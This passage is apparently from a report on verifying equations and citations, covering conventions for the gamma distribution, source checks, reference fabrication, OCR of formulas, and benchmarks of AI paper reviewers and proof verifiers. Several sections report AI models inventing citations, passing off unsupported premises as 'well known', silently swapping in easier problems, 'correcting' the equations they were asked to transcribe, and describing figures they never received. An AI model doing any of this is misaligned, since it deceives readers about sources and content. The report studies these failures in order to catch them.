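| Density, for x > 0 | β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α) | x^(α−1) e^(−x/β) / (β^α Γ(α)) |
| Mean | α/β | αβ |
| Mean when α = 3 and β = 2 | 1.5 | 6 |

(Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(3) = 2.)

A document that takes the density from a book using the first convention and the mean from a book using the second will give a mean four times too large, even though it copies both formulas exactly.

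Integrating x times the density reveals this mistake, because the result is 1.5, not 6. Checking units also reveals it, because a rate is measured per hour, so αβ can't be a waiting time. A test with β = 1 misses the mistake because the rate and scale conventions then agree. A test that the total probability is 1 also misses it, because both densities are valid. A simulation can even appear to confirm the wrong mean if the software treats β as a scale. Given the parameters 3 and 2, the standard gamma generator in NumPy, a Python library, does this and produces waits that average about 6. The one in the programming language R treats the 2 as a rate, and its waits average about 1.5.

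### The source check, step by step

A source check compares an equation or theorem in a document with the work it is cited from. It has six steps:

1. Confirm that the cited work exists.
2. Find the exact equation or theorem, and note the edition or version.
3. Transcribe it, along with the definitions of its symbols.
4. Translate its notation and conventions into the document's.
5. Compare its hypotheses with the situation in the document.
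6. Confirm that it supports the use the document makes of it.

Suppose a document about the help line defines β as a rate, cites a textbook for the mean αβ, and concludes that half of the waits are shorter than 6 hours. The textbook exists, the formula is on the cited page, and the document's copy matches it, so a checker would find nothing wrong in the first three steps.

The fourth step shows that the stated mean is wrong. The textbook's β is a scale, equal to 1 divided by the document's β, so the textbook's formula for the mean becomes α/β in the document's notation. This gives a mean of 1.5 hours. The fifth step reveals no further problem, because the formula requires only positive values of α and β, which the document uses.

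The sixth step reveals another mistake. Half of the waits are shorter than the median, not the mean. The median here is about 1.34 hours, and about 58% of waits are shorter than 1.5 hours. The textbook's formula is therefore the wrong one for this conclusion, even with the correct β.

### References to works that don't exist

Fabricated references are still uncommon in published papers, but they have increased quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that 1 in 2,828 papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language processing conferences rose from 0.28%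 in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The conference rate for 2025 is about twelve times the biomedical rate, though the two studies may not have been equally good at detecting fabrications.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports that about 0.14% of the references in 50 surveys of language model research were fabricated, most of them in a few papers. The fabricated references combine real names, titles and journals into publications that don't exist, so finding a real author or a similar title isn't enough to show that a reference is real. The title, authors and year should all match a single record in a library catalog or publisher's database.

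An automatic reference check that accepts partial matches can easily go wrong. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built one for *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) that accepted a reference if one author's surname matched a search result or the titles shared at least half their words. In one case, it marked a real work on number theory as verified by matching it to a paper about gravitational waves, because the two had part of an author's surname in common. A fabricated reference with the same surname would have passed too.

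### Reading formulas from PDFs and images

Once the checker has found the equation, copying it accurately can be difficult. A PDF records characters and their positions but usually not the structure of the equation. It may place a small α slightly above a β without recording that the α is an exponent. Software has to infer that from the layout, and in a scan it has to recognize the characters as well. Earlier sections described two false alarms that began when text extraction dropped a bar and a square root.

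Copying from the LaTeX source avoids the problem, but the source often isn't available. One large research collection has 8.1 million papers extracted from PDFs and only 1.5 million with LaTeX (Horn and Keuper, 2025, *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DOCR-Inspector*, sort the errors that such software makes into 28 types. Five of them concern formulas displayed on their own line. The table applies these five to the gamma density with β as a rate, and the last column assumes α = 3 and β = 2:

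| Type of error | Possible result | How a checker could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Formula read as ordinary text | βαxα−1e−βx/Γ(α) | The exponents are gone |
| Broken syntax | A fraction with a missing brace | The LaTeX doesn't compile |
| Part missing | β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) | Total probability is 2 |
| Wrong structure | β^α x^(α−1) e^(−β) x / Γ(α) | Total probability is infinite |
| Wrong character | β^α x^(α−1) e^(−8x) / Γ(α) | Total probability is 1/64 |

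The last three types of error are the most dangerous because the equations still compile and look plausible. Formulas within a sentence have three error types of their own, in which the software misses the formula, misreads it, or writes similar formulas in inconsistent styles.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes tests in which one system turned a subscript t in an insurance formula into division by t, another added a minus sign inside an exponential, and a third read the Greek letter δ as the digit 5.

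Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because the test pages differ. The best formula score in those tests was 77.8 out of 100, from Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged over clean images, digitally degraded ones, and real photographs or screenshots. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 98.5 on the same measure for a standard set of pages.

Both figures come from comparing characters, so they don't show the share of formulas that came out right. A wrong sign in a 50-character formula lowers that formula's score by only 2 points. If every formula had 50 characters and every error affected just one of them, a score of 98.5 would mean that three formulas in four contained an error. The same score could mean that 1.5% of formulas were missing and the rest were perfect. Horn and Keuper found that formulas with misplaced superscripts or subscripts sometimes got full marks.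 The scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.34, compared with 0.78 for the best language model judges.

Pass-or-fail tests are easier to interpret. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) report in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that their own system scored 90.5 out of 100 on such tests for tables and formulas, the best of nine systems. Roughly one test in ten failed. Some failures are probably harmless, because according to Horn and Keuper the formula tests require the output to look identical to the original, so a/b fails if the original has a stacked fraction.

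Handwritten formulas are harder for AI models to read than printed ones. *Uni-MuMER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system tested read 82.9% of handwritten formulas correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash read 65.6%. Newer models may do better, but someone checking a formula from handwritten lecture notes should still compare every character with the page.

A model can also correct a mistake it was supposed to copy. For *DiploMat* (2026), Kawakatsu and Ishiyama assembled false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from samples of real handwriting and asked models to transcribe them. Sometimes a model wrote 333, the correct product, though the page clearly had a 5. On clean images, ten open models made such corrections in 1.0% to 10.4% of their readings. When the models received the same equations as typed text, the rate was at most 0.7%.

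Ordinary misreadings can't explain most of the repairs. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama measured how often each model confused one digit with another and calculated how many true equations those confusions should produce by chance. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 repairs (1.2% of its readings), compared with the 1.6 repairs expected from its usual confusions. The open models often read a digit correctly when asked for it alone but changed it when transcribing the whole equation.

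These were handwritten sums, so the rate for printed formulas could be quite different. But a repair is especially harmful in a source check, because it can hide an error in the source or make a misquotation seem to match. It helps to ask the model about a doubtful sign or exponent separately, then check the page.

### Premise smuggling

A source check starts from a citation, so it can miss a false claim that has none. Suppose a document adds the waiting times on two independent help lines, one with two calls per hour and the other with five, and says without a citation that the total is "well known" to follow a gamma distribution. The claim is false because the theorem behind it requires both waits to have the same rate.

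Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this premise smuggling: a proof relies on a substantial claim without proving it or citing a source. It is one of four kinds of failure they identified from mathematicians' comments on AI answers in the first round of First Proof:

- **Citation fabrication.** The model invents a paper or a lemma, or attributes a result to somebody who didn't prove it.
- **Premise smuggling.** The model presents an unsupported claim as background knowledge.
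- **Silent reformulation.** The model solves an easier problem than the one in the question.
- **Compatibility gap.** Each local step works, but the model never checks that the pieces fit together.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee studied the first two by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs on three of the ten First Proof questions. All eight were wrong. The citation checker described above found 22 references and matched 16, and none of the other six was confirmed as a fabrication. But a manual audit found premise smuggling in every proof.

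In one case, the question was whether shifting a certain random field produces an equivalent probability distribution, meaning one that agrees with the original on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no. The model's argument began with the claim that the original distribution was equivalent to a simpler one, followed by the sentence "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, which the question specified. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it, so checking the later steps would not have exposed the error.

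The researchers then tried to find such claims automatically. A program searched for sentences containing phrases such as "standard argument", "well-known" and "clearly", and a language model checked whether the proof depended on an unsupported claim in each one. The program flagged six sentences. The model confirmed five and crashed on the sixth. All five confirmed flags were correct, and they came from four of the eight affected proofs.

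This sample is far too small to give a reliable error rate. With five correct flags out of five, the true precision could be as low as about 55%. The share of affected proofs found could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, and that range assumes the eight proofs were independent, when they were repeated attempts at only three questions. One author alone decided which claims counted as smuggled. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also well behind the best systems, such as OpenAI's entry, which had solved about five of the ten questions.

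Stronger models do this too. In the first round of First Proof, one of them made the same false claim about the random field and also called it a fundamental result, according to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee. Searching for such phrases takes almost no effort and gives a reader a list of sentences to question.

The four proofs that the search missed had no telltale phrase. In three of them, the model used established results outside the conditions in which they hold. One applied a real theorem about an integral to a version with an extra factor, and that factor was the point of the question. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think that checking the conditions of each named theorem would have caught these three. This is the fifth step of the source check, applied to every theorem the proof uses, cited or not. In the fourth proof, the model expanded an expression by the rules of ordinary algebra, which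 don't hold for the random field involved. There was no theorem to look up, so a reviewer would have had to check the expansion itself.

### When the source is wrong

An equation can match its source and still be false because the source contains a mistake. One formula in NIST's printed handbook, for example, has the wrong sign, so an exact copy of it would also be wrong. Attempts to prove published theorems in Lean have sometimes revealed that a theorem lacks an assumption it needs.

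The version of the cited source matters as well. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported a fabrication rate of 17%, about 120 times the corrected figure, because of errors in how the software extracted and classified citations. A document that cites the first version for 17% quotes it accurately, but a checker who opened only the latest version might think the writer had invented the number.

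For an equation that matters, the checker should look for corrections and later versions, and recompute the result where possible. Agreement with a second book is good evidence only if its author derived the formula independently, because authors copy formulas from each other. If the source turns out to be wrong, the document should give the correct equation and mention the change. Otherwise, the next person to compare the two may put the error back.

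## How well AI reviewers find errors in technical papers

An AI reviewer can check a paper's equations, numbers and citations in a few minutes. In a benchmark from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 76% of the mathematical errors researchers had planted in astrophysics papers and 91% of those in machine learning papers. But leading systems also reported mathematical errors in the unaltered papers, and a checking program classified 30% of those reports in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning as false.

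Detection rates from other tests range from 12% to 90%. Better models account for some of that spread, but much of it comes from how the researchers obtained the errors and what they asked the reviewer to do.

### Known errors and planted errors

Researchers can measure detection either on papers that the authors later corrected or retracted, or on good papers in which they have planted errors.

Known errors are real mistakes that got past the authors and often the referees. But a collection of them contains only errors that somebody noticed, which may be easier to find than the rest. The papers may also contain unreported errors, and a reviewer that finds one is penalized for a false alarm. For this reason, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses mathematics preprints with flawed results that the authors later fixed, treats its false-positive counts as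 upper bounds.

Researchers who plant errors in papers can choose how many of each kind to include and how difficult to make them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models quickly reached the maximum score, so Litvak made the errors harder over several rounds. The best system found 71 of the final 100, but this score depends on when Litvak stopped making the errors harder as well as on the system.

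A planted error can also be easier to find than a natural one because the rest of the paper is still right. Suppose someone changes the minus sign to a plus in a correct paper's resonance formula, ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ². Any resonance frequency calculated elsewhere in the paper will then contradict the formula. An author who got the sign wrong while deriving the formula would probably use the wrong sign in the calculations too, leaving no contradiction to notice.

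### SPOT and FLAWS

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, and most of the others were duplicated images or inconsistent data. In May 2025, the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

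The overall recall and the 6.1% precision both understate how well o3 checked mathematics. Recall covers all kinds of error, and when o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. Precision counts every report outside the answer key as false. Together the two rates imply that o3 made roughly 315 reports, about four per paper, of which 19 matched the key. Based on case studies with experts, Son and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that the others were real errors. However, experts confirmed 83.2% of the GPT-5 reports they checked for Bianchi and colleagues, so most reports can be right even when few match an answer key.

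A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, by Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), tested two AI reviewers on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into segments and reviews each one closely, found 26, or 89.7%. Because the test included only 29 errors, the tool's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

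Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the original 21.1%, but that figure covers all 91 errors, including those in images. They also used a more lenient grader. AI reviewers have therefore improved at checking mathematics since 2025, but by less than the comparison suggests. Jayaram and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this test.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the other early benchmark, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert 713 errors into machine learning papers. Each error was meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 was the best reviewer. Its list of up to ten suspicious passages included the error 39.1% of the time, but its top choice was right only 9% of the time.

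Xi and colleagues made the test harder on purpose by having each model search the altered papers for the errors it had planted, then discarding the ones it found. At that stage GPT-5 found 726 of its 1,358 remaining errors, or 53%. Discarding them was reasonable, but it means that the 39.1% figure greatly understates how often GPT-5 would have found an ordinary planted error.

GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own errors in the final test after missing all of them in the earlier search. A looser rule for matching reports to errors may explain part of this, but the result still suggests that a model's failure to find an error in one search is weak evidence that a passage is correct.

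### The Skepthical benchmark

Zubeldia and colleagues built a benchmark to compare Skepthical, their own reviewer, with eleven others. Unlike the two tests above, it measures false alarms well and separates small errors from large ones. It uses 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine learning preprints from one day in July, all too recent for the models to have seen in training.

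The study used three altered copies of each paper, each with four errors: one in the mathematics, one in a number, one in a claim about a cited work, and one "general" error such as a typo or a contradiction between sections. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total. The study also used an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms.

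Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine learning papers. A program then confirmed that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled. Neither check shows that the edit made the paper wrong, so a few of the "errors" may have been harmless.

The reviewers included three ordinary models, which received the paper and wrote a report in one go. Each did this once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and look up papers, also worked under both sets of instructions. Three other models then voted on whether each report had identified each planted error. The results for mathematical errors were:

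| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 73.8% ± 13 | 77.8% ± 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 75.6% ± 12 | 91.1% ± 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 32.5% ± 17 | 40.0% ± 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 55.0% ± 16 | 77.8% ± 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 2.4% ± 3.6 | 11.1% ± 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 45.2% ± 19 | 62.2% ± 13 |
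| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | One sentence | 19.0% ± 11 | 24.4% ± 16 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Detailed | 71.4% ± 14 | 71.1% ± 16 |
| Skepthical | Its own | 73.8% ± 9.5 | 77.8% ± 11 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Its own | 50.0% ± 19 | Not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | Its own | 2.4% ± 3.6 | 2.2% ± 3.3 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 0% | 0% |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. They are wide because each field had only about 45 mathematical errors, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.5 and Skepthical each found 31 errors in astrophysics, and their rates differ only because GPT-5.5's is out of 41 and Skepthical's is out of 42. Even GPT-5.5's larger lead in machine learning falls just short of statistical significance.

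The table describes reviewers from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then. The last two systems in it are small open models trained specifically to review machine learning papers, but they found almost no errors even in that field.

### The effect of instructions

In astrophysics, Gemini found one of 42 errors when asked for a general referee report and 19 when given detailed instructions. It could evidently detect many of these errors but didn't check for them under the general request. GPT-5.5 checked much of the mathematics without being told to.

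Much shorter instructions can have a large effect too. Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a 471-word version that named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each. Here are GPT-5.5's results with all three versions. The false-alarm columns cover reports of every kind on the unaltered papers, not just reports about mathematics:

| Length of instructions | Mathematical errors found, astrophysics | Reports judged false, astrophysics | Mathematical errors found, machine learning | Reports judged false, machine learning |
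|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words | 73.8% | 8.7% | 77.8% | 9.2% |
| 471 words | 90.5% | 17.1% | 91.1% | 21.4% |
| 5,946 words | 75.6% | 3.4% | 91.1% | 13.0% |

In astrophysics, the 471-word version found the most errors but had five times the false-alarm rate of the longest one. Most of the extra false alarms were about mathematics. The medium version might suit someone with time to check every report, but someone with only an hour might prefer the long one.

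Weaker models also find more errors when told to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and tested two older open-weight models that can read images. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt included a sentence telling them to cross-check the paper's claims. None of the errors were in equations, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the models check mathematics.

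Alharbi's audit also gives a reason to distrust confident reviews. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the models had never received. When the models were given the figures, they found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores.

### Sign errors and notation drift

The benchmark's severity levels ought to show whether AI reviewers overlook small mathematical errors. Averaged over the reviewers that found more than a handful of errors, the detection rates were:

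| Mathematical errors | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle: a minor term's sign, a coefficient, or a limit of a sum or integral | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Clear: a missing term, a wrong operation or a wrong overall factor | 40.4% | 58.5% |
| Blatant: mismatched units or array shapes, a wrong formula or a false limit | 59.3% | 64.4% |

Severity made less difference than one might expect, and in astrophysics the trend could easily be chance. This is partly because some severity labels don't match how easy the error is to notice. One "subtle" error changed the start of a sum from n = 1 to n = 0 when the terms had n² in the denominator, which made the first term a division by zero. One "clear" error removed the number 8.7 from a published formula for estimating the amount of gas in a galaxy. The altered formula still looks reasonable, so a reader would have to know the original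 or try some values to see the problem.

Zubeldia and colleagues don't give a separate rate for sign flips. The nearest figure is in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), for which Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields. One category was small mathematical edits, such as flipped signs, changed subscripts and altered numbers. The best system, the open-source reviewer OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 47.3% of these edits (95% confidence interval 34% to 61%) and 83.3% of the planted false claims.

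OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and assumptions. This helped considerably with false claims, of which GPT-5.5 found only 67.0% in a single reading, but hardly helped with small mathematical edits, of which a single reading found 45.8%. GPT-5.5 ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered both figures. The researchers also examined 40 planted errors by hand and judged seven to be doubtful or not errors at all. Altered numbers were among the main sources of these cases, so the true detection rate for small mathematical errors may be somewhat higher.

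A reviewer with a 47.3% chance of finding each sign error would find all three in a document only about 11% of the time. This assumes that detections are independent, as they nearly were within papers in the Skepthical benchmark.

There is even less evidence about notation drift. The benchmark includes it among the subtle general errors, along with typos and broken references. Reviewers found 53.5% of that group in astrophysics and 71.1% in machine learning, but their results on notation alone are unknown. In the published example, the researchers changed f to F in one equation while the surrounding text kept f. The change in the oscillator passage is probably harder to notice, because the letter γ stays the same while its meaning changes.

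### When tools helped

Running code helped most with numerical errors. For example, one altered astrophysics paper claimed that a method was about 200 times faster and cut a 13-hour computation to 6 minutes, but 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics in a single reading with detailed instructions, and 91.1% with the same instructions in Claude Code, where it could run programs. Its detection of mathematical errors rose from 55.0% to 71.4%.

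The agent wrote 21 substantial Python scripts across the astrophysics tests when given detailed instructions, but none when given a one-sentence request. With the one-sentence request, it also found fewer errors than the same model working without tools. On the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to check, the tools made no significant difference under detailed instructions.

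Retrieving sources mattered most when the models didn't already know the literature. In one paper, the researchers changed a percentage quoted from another study from 14.3% to 16.5%, which hardly anyone could detect without opening the source. Skepthical, which downloads cited papers and compares them with the claims, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system found more than 26.7%, including Claude Code, which could also fetch papers but never did.

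In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 57.8% without opening any sources. These errors were easier to spot from general knowledge than those in astrophysics. One model classified 14 of the 45 as errors that someone familiar with the field could reject without looking anything up, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But the models also did better on errors that seemed to require the source, so they probably had more knowledge of machine learning papers. Results for a report on an obscure subject are likely to be closer to those in astrophysics.

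Even with retrieval, Skepthical missed about half the citation errors. Its citation module selects at most ten claims from a paper, then up to three more that look suspicious, and most of the errors it missed were in claims it had never selected. For a document with 60 cited formulas, it would be safer to give the reviewer a list of all 60.

Skepthical's mathematics module, which uses algebra software, found only seven of the 31 mathematical errors that the system identified in astrophysics papers. Models reading the whole paper found the other 24. The software may have found so few because papers state many equations without deriving them, which leaves it nothing to compare them with. The split is approximate because Claude assigned the errors to modules in a single pass.

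Because of all this checking, Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per astrophysics paper, while an ordinary model with detailed instructions took two minutes and cost $0.55. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word instructions found 68.9% of errors of all kinds, nearly as many as Skepthical, which found 70.6%. But only 2.8% of Skepthical's reports were false alarms, compared with 17.1% of GPT-5.5's.

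### False alarms

A detection rate is uninformative if the reviewer objects to every paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes giving three open models the full text of published articles and asking whether the articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and one for almost all of them. That model would flag nearly any faulty paper, but its answer wouldn't help distinguish faulty papers from sound ones.

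Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested did much better, and fewer than 10% of their reports on unaltered papers were judged false. But that rate covers reports of all kinds. Among the leading systems, 30% of the reports about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the reports about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of all the false alarms in each field.

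These percentages depend on Skepthical's own mathematics module, which the researchers used to decide whether a reported mathematical error was real. The module had already screened Skepthical's reports once, so it may have been more likely to approve them than another system's. It can also make mistakes, particularly when it has to translate an equation before checking it. Nobody compared its verdicts on false alarms with a human expert's.

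The percentages would probably be lower for an unedited AI-written chapter, which is likely to contain more real errors than a finished research paper.

Authors who have used AI reviewers report a similar mixture of useful comments and mistakes. Google offered an earlier version of the Paper Assistant Tool to authors at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. In a survey, 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Some also said it found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix (12% at STOC and 35% at ICML). The survey received responses for fewer than one in five reviewed submissions, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply.

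Authors can also reject correct comments. Users of the public version of OpenAIReview gave 283 comments a thumbs-down. A language model sorted these by likely reason, and Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample of its labels. By this count, 38.5% of the comments were false alarms and 17.3% were trivial, but 22.3% were correct.

### Combining reviewers

Different models miss different errors, so using several can raise the detection rate. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83.3% of their planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system.

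In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 26.7%. They showed almost no tendency to find the same errors, so together they would have caught about 60%. A user would also have to read two sets of false alarms, and neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how many false alarms the larger groups produced. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. Adding ten more systems could easily produce more comments than anyone would read.

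In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader would expect. Psychology papers rarely contain theorems, but a theorem that lacks a necessary condition has a similar fault, because there is no wrong symbol on the page for the reviewer to notice. The Skepthical benchmark includes terms deleted from formulas but has no category for missing conditions, so it may overestimate how well AI reviewers check theorems.

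### Applying the results to other documents

The AI judges in the Skepthical benchmark probably counted slightly too many errors as found. One of the researchers went through 132 decisions about a single astrophysics paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 127 of them. In the other five, the models had counted an error as found and the researcher had not. The overall detection rate on that paper was 34.8% according to the models and 31.1% according to the researcher. If the models overcounted by the same proportion throughout, GPT-5.5's 75.6% in astrophysics would fall to about 68%, but one paper is too little evidence to make that correction with confidence.

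*K2-Horizon* describes a newer benchmark that avoids artificial errors. It contains 200 mathematics preprints with 717 known issues, based mostly on corrections that the authors later made. The paper tests eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any in the Skepthical benchmark. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the others reported between two and seven. The benchmark measures only recall, so a model can improve its score by reporting more issues, with no penalty for wrong ones. Experts would have to check the extra reports to find out how much of GPT-6 Astra's advantage comes from better mathematics.

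The detection rates in the Skepthical benchmark may not hold for longer documents. Every paper in the benchmark had 20 pages or fewer, and half of the machine learning papers had nine or fewer. A model can read a paper of that length in one pass and still have room to work through the equations. The benchmark gives no detection rate for a 60-page textbook chapter, or for a proof as long as the 199-page manuscript that OpenAI released in October.

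## Making an AI reviewer stricter on long proofs

Asking a model "Is this proof correct?" works poorly on a long argument, because the model has to find a possible mistake among all the steps before it can judge it, and has to keep track of exactly what the earlier steps established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives an example from a contest problem. The proof showed that a set couldn't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The error is easy to see when the two statements are side by side, but much harder to see in the middle of a long proof.

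### Repeating the check

One way to catch more errors is to have the AI reviewer check the proof repeatedly. If each pass has a 30% chance of catching a given error, and the passes are independent, the chance that twelve passes all miss it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%.

But the 30% may be an average over very different errors. Suppose that, for half of the errors, a model catches each one 60% of the time, and that it never catches the others. One pass still finds 30% of the errors on average, but twelve passes miss about half of them because the misses are correlated, so the passes tend to fail on the same errors.

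A draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which says that a certain number attached to elliptic curves is always 1 or −1, may be an example. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved the conjecture with extensive help from AI and described in *On The Manin Constant* how they checked the draft. Chi ran twelve independent checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify, the system that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. The claim presumably fails because many p-adic numbers aren't rational. The error affected three places, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A later run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

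Twelve misses would be surprising if each check had a 30% chance of finding the error. With a 5% chance, twelve independent checks would all miss it 54% of the time. The case therefore suggests that ordinary checks were unlikely to find this error, but it can't show whether the misses were correlated. Testing for correlation would take repeated checks of many known errors. One success also doesn't show how often OSVerify misses errors that an ordinary check would catch.

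The main summary of the case is in the notes of Liu, a participant who co-wrote both the Manin paper and the OSVerify paper, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The three accounts list different models for the twelve checks.

Liu also describes an AI-assisted proof of Kamnitzer's conjecture that two differently constructed bases are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. These three misses are weaker evidence of a shared blind spot, because three independent reviews that each had a 30% chance of catching an error would all miss it 34% of the time.

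*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* provides better evidence, using a benchmark built from First Proof's June referee reports, with 24 known errors in 16 proofs. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one pass over each whole proof. More passes added almost nothing, so the model evidently kept missing the same errors. If the misses had been independent and the errors equally hard, a second pass would have raised the rate to 79%.

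Repetition helped more on 100 preprints containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, although GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the errors after eight passes. In the 2025 SPOT tests by Son and colleagues, models rarely found the same error again across eight runs. How much another pass helps depends on the model and the errors, so it is worth measuring the benefit before paying for twelve passes.

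### How many objections should count

When several reviews disagree, a majority vote is a poor way to find errors. If twelve independent reviews each have a 30% chance of catching a fatal error, at least one will catch it 98.6% of the time, but seven or more will catch it only about 4% of the time, which makes the vote much less strict than a single review.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting had almost no effect. They proposed rejecting a proof if any one review finds an error, and tested three versions of this rule:

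- **Simple:** review the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** divide the proof into chunks and review each one closely.
- **Progressive:** review the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, stopping once a review finds an error.

The progressive version performed best overall, but all three versions can reject too many valid proofs. If each review wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, at least one of twelve independent reviews will reject a valid proof 46% of the time.

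Whether a stricter reviewer's rejections are justified depends heavily on the model. Huang and colleagues examined solutions that the progressive method rejected but human graders had marked as correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine were for critical errors that the graders had missed, nine were for minor faults, and two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 13 of 15 were nonsense.

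Other systems build the strictness into their instructions. The verifier in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, must reject a proof if it found any gap in a step that the argument depends on, even one it considered minor. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a research system that rejects a proof for one concrete fatal defect, however many reviews approve it. Its final check reads the assembled document as a single argument and looks for notation or definitions that change between sections. Checking each section separately could miss the two meanings of γ in the oscillator passage.

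### How OSVerify works

OSVerify gives the search for errors and the judgment of them to separate agents:

1. A model divides the solution in two at a natural boundary, then divides each half again. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven overlapping parts.
2. For each part, an agent called the proposer lists possible errors. It sees the full solution, and for each error it must identify the disputed passage, explain what is wrong and say what the error would invalidate.
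3. A second agent, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes for any one error. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

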